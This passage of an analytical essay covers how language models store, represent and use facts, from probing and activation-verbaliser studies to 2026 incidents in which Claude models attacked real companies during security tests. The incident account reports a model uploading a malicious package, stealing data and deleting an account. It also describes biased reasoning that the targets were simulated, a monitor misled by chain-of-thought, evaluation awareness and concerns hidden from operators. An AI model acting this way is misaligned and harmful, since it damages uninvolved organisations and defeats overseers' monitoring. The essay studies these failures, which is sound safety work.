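The payroll agent had to combine the retention rule with what the folder contained. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this kind of step in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts never appeared in the same training document. The models learned the individual facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

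The answers about single facts show that the models had stored both facts. To test whether activating the missing name would help, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 so that its activations would represent Hay when it processed "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the couples in the training questions but not for new ones. The spouse's name was therefore apparently not active on new questions, though the researchers checked only one layer and one position in the text.

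They also suggest that the name could be active but unusable for finding the birthplace. In training, the model learned to produce "Hay" after reading about Russ and, separately, to produce a birthplace after reading "Hay". Activations suited to writing a name may not work as the input for looking up a fact about that person. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model then reads it like any other word.

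Whichever explanation is right, the models never stored the conclusion that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. In Audi's terms, they had at most a disposition to form that belief, and only when they could write out their reasoning. The experiment therefore shows more about drawing a conclusion from stored facts than about failing to recall a fact.

The payroll agent had an easier task than these models because it had learned the law from ordinary training text and had the folder's name in its context. When Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 only one of the two facts and relied on its existing knowledge for the other, it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions immediately. The model also did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt.

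Newer models are much better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of such questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini's score was 46 per cent without meaningless filler after the question (counting from 1 to 300). There is also a small chance that the 60 per cent figure is too high, because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off and some of its reasoning may have gone undetected. Every model still failed all or nearly all questions that required four facts in a row.

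### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers to a question. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

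One of the study's questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Three methods scored the answers for a version of Google's Gemma model.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly |
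|---|---|
| Probability that the model would write the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability that the model would call the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

The probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method across about 1,700 questions and three models of modest size. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in a thousand attempts.

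The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. This is good evidence that the models stored something relevant, but weaker evidence about what was active, because the probe read the activations after the researchers had given the model a candidate answer. The answer "Volvo Buses" might call up the B58 even if "B58" doesn't call up Volvo Buses, and that one-way association would also explain the result.

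The probe may also have detected something simpler than knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied a very small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, though the right answer to half of them was "no". A probe could separate the two halves well, but so could the model's output probabilities. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without access to its activations. They argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is like this.

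Their argument doesn't remove the gap in *Inside-Out*, because that paper compares rankings, and moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. But they also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, simple features such as length predicted correctness about as well as a probe, or better. A probe that ranks company names might benefit from similar clues, though it probably doesn't rely on them entirely. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked at factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong. Probes of a model's own activations predicted its success modestly but consistently better than probes of the other model's activations. They found no such advantage for mathematics.

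### Facts never learned and facts not recalled

Calderon and colleagues studied whether factual errors come from "empty shelves" (facts a model never stored) or "lost keys" (facts it stored but can't reach). To test storage, they showed a model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact in question and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without written reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's responses to either task were correct. They counted it as known only if the model did equally well, without the passage, on each of four questions, two in each direction.

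By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95 and 98 per cent of 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between 26 and 34 per cent. Recall of stored facts failed most often for obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from rarely visited pages and recalled 63.3 per cent of those. It had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from popular pages and recalled 84.6 per cent of those.

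The passage might have let a model guess a fact it hadn't stored, though the researchers chose facts they thought were hard to guess. A bigger problem is that a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but counts as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six. It will pass at least one storage task for 99 per cent of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four recall questions for only 66 per cent (0.9⁴). It would seem unable to recall about a third of the facts it had stored, although it was equally good at every task.

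The same arithmetic would make obscure facts look almost as well stored as popular ones but much harder to recall. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of passing each task, it would seem to have stored 96 per cent of facts and to recall 41 per cent. A model that fails one question about a fact probably tends to fail the others, so the true effect must be smaller. But some of the gap between storage and recall must come from how the study defines them. It would be fairer to compare one storage task with one recall question.

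Varying only how much a model can think before it answers gives cleaner evidence, because the question and the weights stay the same. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6 per cent of one set of factual questions without reasoning. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated over and over, accuracy rose to 26.2 per cent. The filler contains no information, so the gain came from the model itself. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the extra computation contributed to the gain, not just the switch to reasoning mode.

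They also took related facts from the model's earlier reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The model might have inferred some answers from the related facts, but most of the questions were simple and called for a single fact. We would also expect related facts to help if the answer was stored and needed a better prompt. This result is the closest parallel to Kate, who had the date in memory and might have recalled it if she had had a calmer minute.

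*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't search their stored knowledge as well as they could by default, and that training them with rewards for correct answers improves this. How easily a model can recall a fact therefore depends partly on choices the developer makes after the model has learned it.

### One degree of belief across sixteen prompts

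*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to think that a model's answers are more unified than these experiments suggest. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used sixteen prompts for each case to elicit probabilities, decisions or responses to bets.

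They then tried to explain all sixteen answers by one number, *z*, the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. α and β are fixed for each prompt, and only *z* varies from patient to patient. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If the model had no consistent belief about each patient, a *z* inferred from some of its answers would not predict the others.

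The predictions were accurate for the most capable models. Given two cases with different answers, they put the cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were less consistent, and their decisions often changed when the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

However, the prompts all supplied the evidence, raised the question and told the model to reason before answering, so the models didn't have to recall a fact that nobody had mentioned. Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs that the models formed on the spot and that varied between runs. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, the particular line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave. So *z* describes a model's belief once it has considered a question, which is closer to occurrent than to dispositional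 belief.

If the payroll agent was a capable model and had considered whether the deletion was lawful, it would probably have given compatible answers when asked for a probability or a decision. But we can't infer from this whether it would have considered the law at all.

### One fact or a bundle of abilities

Overall, the evidence suggests that a stored fact is a set of abilities that depend on the prompt. A model can complete a passage but fail to answer a question about it, or answer in one direction but not the other. Training can add one of these abilities without the rest, though they tend to go together, especially in capable models. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as stored but not directly known, and at most 20 per cent of those they classed as not stored. It is therefore useful to say that a model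 "has" a fact, just as it is useful to say that someone knows French even if they read it well and speak it badly. This summary is not useful when a task depends on one particular ability, as interpreting at a meeting depends on speaking.

This doesn't undermine the idea of dispositional knowledge, but a definition of misalignment that relies on it must say which ability it means. If success under at least one prompt is enough, the best models already know nearly everything in an encyclopaedia, which strengthens the objection that almost nothing counts as a mistake under a stored-knowledge standard. If a model must succeed under every prompt, GPT-5 doesn't know a large part of what it can recite. Access tables avoid the choice by recording each ability separately.

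In all of these experiments, the researchers asked the model a question that called for the fact. The recall rates they measured are therefore probably higher than the rate at which an agent would recall the same facts during a task that doesn't ask for them, such as the payroll clean-up.

Most of the experiments also rely on inferring from a model's wrong answers that the fact was not active. This inference can be unreliable, since the activations of the small model that always said "yes" still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones.

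## Evidence that models represent facts they do not act on

Researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour whether a fact that would have changed its answer was active when it answered, so they look at the model's activations, usually with a probe.

### How a probe works

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and paired each one with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. They fed the pairs to LLaMA-7B, a small open model, and recorded its activations at the last token of each answer. They did this separately for each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained the simplest kind of probe:

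p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers the head produced, and θ is a list of the same length that training adjusts to separate true answers from false ones. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability. Li and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the pairs and tested on the rest. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing, but the best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

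They also reported a 40 per cent gap between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's own answers, and took this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it writes. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it only had to judge a supplied answer, while the model had to produce one.

Even a fair comparison would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, as with the Othello probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even if the activations don't contain the information.

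Li and colleagues tested whether the signal for truth affects what a model writes by shifting the activations of the most informative heads in the "true" direction as it wrote. This raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. Some of the gain may have come from evasion, since "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the researchers found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The experiment still shows that the model responds to a stronger signal, but not that the original, weaker signal had been affecting its answers.

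### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed information from the activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, to test whether it relied on grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They trained a probe to detect a property, deleted the part of the activations that the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no simple probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

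Deleting anything from a model's activations can damage its performance, so the same number of random directions was also deleted for comparison. The table gives results for three of the six properties, from tests in which the word to be predicted was visible to BERT.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before editing | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
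| Part of speech (broad classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase begins | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the beginnings of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the result for phrases shows that a probe can succeed on information the model isn't using.

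A claim that a model isn't using a fact has to specify where in the model. Elazar and colleagues edited activations near the end of BERT's processing and suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The same thing could happen with the payroll agent. Suppose it works out from the retention rule that the company will be fined, and engineers then remove the rule but leave the prediction of a fine. The agent would behave as before, so the rule would seem unused even though the agent had already used it to predict the fine.

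### Hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report an apparent case of unused knowledge. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. Given one hazardous and one harmless case picked at random, a probe of the model's activations would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between these percentages as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

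That figure is much too high. It is a ranking score minus a hit rate, and the two measure different things. The hit rate was also too low, because the researchers scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. When they refined the search, the hit rate rose to 73 per cent.

The probe's score may also mostly reflect the wording of the cases rather than any conclusion the model had reached, since probes on the earliest activations already scored 0.96. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patient encounters. A classifier that could only tell the doctor's cases from the real messages would score about 0.83. The model still missed 39 hazards under the refined search, but the study doesn't establish that it had recognised them internally.

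Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the misses by editing activations. Pushing them towards the pattern typical of hazards the model had caught fixed 5 of 79 misses and made 5 of 65 correct answers wrong. A random push did about the same. Pushing ten times as hard fixed 19 misses and made 4 correct answers wrong. They also strengthened twenty patterns associated with hazards, but no outputs changed. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but that current methods can't make it act on that knowledge. But we would expect similar failures if the probe had been detecting vocabulary and writing style, which needn't affect the model's advice.

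One way to tell such cases apart is to compare the probe with the model's preference between answers before that preference becomes a definite "yes" or "no". In the small model that always answered "yes", Villuri and colleagues found that the probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96 per cent of the time, while the model's preference for "yes" did so 89 per cent of the time. In a model about thirteen times larger, the probe's advantage was less than one percentage point.

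They call a model miscalibrated if its preferences reflect the information but a bias towards one answer hides it, and use "concealed" only for information that a probe can find but the preferences don't reflect. A maze task produced a modest example of concealment. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's preference scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, neither did much better than chance, so there was apparently no information to conceal.

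The miscalibrated model was less likely to answer "yes" when a conclusion was invalid, but never by enough to change its answer, so it is not a good example of an unused fact. Similarly, if the retention rule made the agent less likely to carry out a deletion but the agent did so anyway, the rule still counted against the deletion.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a result that is harder to attribute to a bias towards one of two answers. When a model had chosen the wrong value out of about fifty candidates, a probe of its final layer recovered the right one 73.9 per cent of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that the value was "present but not used". The probe result supports "present", but to support "not used" we'd also need to know whether the right value had at least become more likely. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies models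 that process both images and text, therefore adds a different test. It copies activations from an input the model answered correctly into a matching one it answered wrongly, to see whether this restores the right answer.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) has the closest design for agents. It trains one probe to detect whether a model needs a tool and another to detect whether it will call one. Editing the activations can reverse the decision to call a tool. Engineers could likewise probe the payroll agent separately for "the law protects this folder" and "about to delete this folder". If they could stop the deletion by editing only the second signal, they would learn how to control the agent, but not whether the legal fact had affected it.

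### Describing activations in English

A probe can detect only what its designers thought to look for. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a method that needs no question in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser takes the activation from a single token and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the pair minimise the average of

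‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires readable English, so both copies first practise on summaries written by another Claude model. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One safety test gives the model information that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

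Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure rose and fell when such a belief should. They took fifty random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the text for any of them referred to being tested. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Editing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences could be noise.

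Together, these checks are good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented that it was being tested without saying so. They don't show how often this happened, because fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

Unspoken beliefs can still affect behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that wondering about tests may simply be part of how the model recognises misuse, but even on that interpretation the representations affected behaviour.

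Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show this more directly with a toy example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's text for one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations at that token, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. So the model had represented the reward and used it without mentioning it. But the effect is fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

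In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, apparently because it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The verbaliser's text referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. An investigator who looked only at that token might have concluded that it had planned to deceive.

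The verbaliser's descriptions often include made-up details, such as a historical source that a text about Korean records never mentions. Their broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the verbaliser may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. This would be a serious problem in the payroll case, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the agent's model and so probably stores the retention rule too. If an activation carried only "deleting the payroll folder", the verbaliser might add from its stored knowledge that the law forbids this, which would make a stored fact look like a represented one.

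Training does little to prevent such additions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one publicly released version in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the reconstructor to judge which text matched an activation better. The verbaliser's text beat texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one false claim in only 60.2 per cent of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. A single false claim of this kind could change a text from saying that the company must keep certain records to saying that it may discard them.

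### Strengthening the answer that lost

Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, investigated whether a model's internal beliefs cause its answers. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness, but their experiments are relevant here regardless of one's view on that. They used questions that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, such as where George Auriol worked (Paris). They then told the models something false, such as that he worked in London, and asked again. This time the models reasoned in writing before answering, with the two cities as competing answers.

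To measure the strength of each candidate, the researchers took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, the activation scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of a belief *b* over a stretch of reasoning *g* is the average score:

BD(*g*, *b*) = (1 / (|*g*| · *L*)) · Σ ψ(*h*, *b*)

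The sum runs over every activation *h* in the |*g*| tokens and *L* layers, and ψ is the score of 0 or 1. In practice, the sum covered a range of middle and upper layers.

The dominant belief tended to match the final answer. The false answer also gained more ground when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopaedia than when it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post. To test for causation, the researchers took an activation that carried the losing answer and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. This moved the model's preference towards the losing answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the direction and the task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. (The other task was to work out what a pronoun referred to.)

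This is decent evidence that what a model represents while reasoning can influence its answer. But the researchers counted a success whenever the preference shifted, even if the answer stayed the same. Adding an activation about London might also make the word "London" more likely without making the model believe that Auriol worked there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about one of their own experiments, in which they edited a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Their reward experiment is more convincing because the edit mentioned a penalty and changed the model's choice between odd and even numbers.

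The losing answers resemble a retention rule that an agent represents and then overrides. Yalon and colleagues show that strengthening such a representation can change the decision, but they would have had to remove it to find out whether it had any influence at its normal strength.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
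| Asking the model in a new session | The fact is stored | Whether it was active during the task |
| Training a probe | The activations carry the fact, or clues to it | Whether the model worked it out, and whether it used it |
| Reading a verbaliser's text | The activations carry the general theme | Details, and whether the model used them |
| Strengthening the representation | The model can respond to the fact | Whether the fact mattered at its normal strength |
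| Removing or reversing the representation | The decision depended on the fact | Whether the edit removed something else as well |

In every row of the table, a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. A probe may be applied to the wrong layer, and an edit may leave a second copy of the information untouched.

No experiment seems to have distinguished storage, representation and use for the same fact. The nearest is *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied OLMo 2, a family of models. Because the models' training text is public, the researchers could check that a fact had appeared in it and compare this with the model's activations and answers. For subjects that appeared exactly once in the text they searched, the smallest model chose the right answer from four options 54 per cent of the time, while a probe scored 84 per cent.

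Ye and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't directly comparable. The probe measured how well the activations separated correct from incorrect answers, and they might do so because they reflect the model's uncertainty, without representing the right answer. A model also doesn't necessarily store a fact that appears once in its training text. Ye and colleagues didn't remove anything from the activations, so the study can't show which facts the model used.

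### A test on the payroll agent

An experiment on the payroll agent could distinguish all three. Suppose engineers teach two copies of a model the law of an invented country. Copy A learns that employers must keep payroll records for six years, and copy B learns that they must keep them for four. Each copy then clears disks containing payroll folders of various ages. A five-year-old folder is protected under the law copy A learned but not under the law copy B learned, although both copies see the same text.

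The engineers ask each copy how long employers must keep the records, to confirm that the rule is stored. They then train a probe on copy A's activations during clean-ups to tell protected folders from unprotected ones. The probe might be reading only a folder's age from the activations and learning the six-year limit in training, so the engineers train a second probe on the same activations to apply B's four-year limit. If the second probe does just as well, the activations may contain only the age. If the six-year probe does clearly better in copy A and the four-year probe does clearly better in copy B, each copy is probably representing its own rule.

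Finally, they rerun the moment of decision many times after removing from the activations the information that the folder is protected, and again after removing random directions instead. The table shows invented results for copy A and a five-year-old folder, with each figure based on 100 runs. Removing random directions has no effect in any row.

| Situation | States the rule when asked | Probe finds "protected" | Deletes the folder | Deletes it after the removal |
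|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is one line in a long list | 98 | 4 | 95 | 95 |
| The agent has opened the folder but has a tight deadline | 98 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| The agent has opened the folder and has no deadline | 98 | 90 | 60 | 95 |

These results would show the same rule as a stored fact in the first row, a represented fact in the second and a used fact in the third. In the first row, the probe might have missed the rule, so the engineers would need to add the rule to the agent's instructions and check whether the probe then finds it and deletions fall. In the second, the agent might have read the rule but given it no weight, so they would need to check whether the removal changes what the agent writes in its report.

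In the third row, the agent still deletes the folder in 60 runs out of 100. The rule also affected those runs, because it made deletion less likely each time. Nobody could see this from a single run, but investigators could establish it after a real incident if the developer had kept the model's unchanged weights and a complete log. Engineers could then feed in the same text, recompute the activations at the moment of decision, and repeat the choice with and without the rule.

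## The Claude break-ins of 2026 and what the models believed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. On 30 July it attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up and said the models had falsely believed that the systems were part of a simulation. On 9 September it called the models' behaviour misaligned and said it had been too sure about what they believed.

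The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of data called the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 went looking for its assigned target after the test environment shut the target down, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked the company in four runs. In the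 most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

### The July verdict

Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the attacks to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the models formed this belief "arguably reasonably". Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the break-ins would then be mistakes, because a model that believes a real company is part of the exercise doesn't know it is doing harm its developer didn't intend.

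The same report contained evidence against this account. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the date as 2026. The date was correct, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that the scene was staged. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them.

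### The September verdict

By the end of August, Anthropic suspected the models of motivated reasoning. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) left open how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, and whether they had knowingly ignored signs of it.

Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identifies two forms of misalignment. *Biased reasoning* is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify one's actions. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

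Neither definition mentions knowledge. Biased reasoning is a fault in how a model forms its beliefs, and recklessness is a fault in what it is willing to do given those beliefs, so a model can have either without the other. Opus 4.7 correctly believed its target was real and attacked it anyway, so it was reckless without being very biased about what was real. A model that explained away every sign that its target was real, but would stop at once if it thought the target was real, would be biased without being reckless in the same way.

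Anthropic also limited its criticism. In these incidents the models pursued only their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did. It was most concerned about Mythos 5 and ran most of its experiments on that model.

### Evidence with and without its context

During the incident, Mythos 5's chain of thought often commented on the results its tools returned. Anthropic compared these comments with the judgements of fresh copies of the model, which saw one result at a time and nothing else from the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results were likely to come from a real system rather than a simulated one. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated only three results, about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 per cent were real.

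Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the signs. But the gap between 79 and 1 per cent exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had also read a prompt, which the copies hadn't, saying that there was no internet access, and it was reasonable to give that prompt some weight.

In an invented example, the prompt makes a model 99 per cent confident that it is in a simulation. The model then sees a result that is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A copy with no prior opinion would treat this result as evidence of a real system. The original model should still be 97 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, so its comment on that one result might look biased when it isn't. After five such independent results, though, its confidence should have fallen to 29 per cent.

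Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never seriously revisited its conclusion. The results weren't independent, since a very good simulation would produce all of them, so we can't simply multiply the odds. But Mythos 5 also treated realistic details as signs of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If realism is evidence of a simulation, hardly any observation could count against one. This reasoning is better evidence of bias than the comparison with fresh copies.

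The distinction between stored and active facts also doesn't quite fit the experiment. Training could have taught Mythos 5 what the real internet looks like, but the model had to infer during the run that this test was connected to it. In Audi's terms, the fresh copies show that the model had a disposition to form that belief, but not whether it had done so.

The chain of thought also misled Anthropic's automated offline monitor. When run over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

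### Making reality clearer

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by returning to two early moments in the run, editing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. At the second moment, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, evidence that the systems were real raised the share of continuations in which it said they might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of continuations, whether the researchers had added evidence of reality, evidence of a simulation or nothing. In one continuation it wrote that this seemed to be the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

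When the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22 per cent of continuations, however, it searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

The indifferent agent in the earlier payroll example would have carried on even then, so Mythos 5 did give some weight to whether its targets were real. It seems to have treated the remaining chance that it was in a simulation as permission to continue, which fits Anthropic's description of recklessness. The model may also respond differently to plain statements than to clues, whatever it infers from the clues.

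The researchers also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder, which was still in its context. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in all three incidents. A fact can evidently lose much of its influence within a few steps, so proof that a model read something is weak evidence that it was still taking it into account when it acted.

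### What Mythos 5 said when interrupted

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, soon after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. It later rose to about 30 per cent, after a summary had replaced the model's accumulated text for the second time.

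This is a real case of the problem of which moment counts. Around the time Mythos 5 settled on the harmful act, it was ready to admit that real people might suffer, but when it carried out the act, it would have said there was nothing to worry about. The earlier moment seems the right one for judging the decision to upload, as it is for a planned theft. But a thief doesn't usually come to believe, between the plan and the theft, that the shop is a film set. Mythos 5 also had to keep finding new ways to get the package published, and it made those later choices while denying that there was any risk.

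The questions may have brought the risk to mind, so the answers are weak evidence of what the model had in mind during the uninterrupted run. The answers were also inconsistent. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, often as a hedge such as 10 per cent, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent.

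Nothing had happened between the two answers to make a simulation more likely, but the new answer made it easier to continue. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people, though it says the effect isn't large. Alternatively, promising privacy might prompt a model to produce a confession.

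### What the activations suggest

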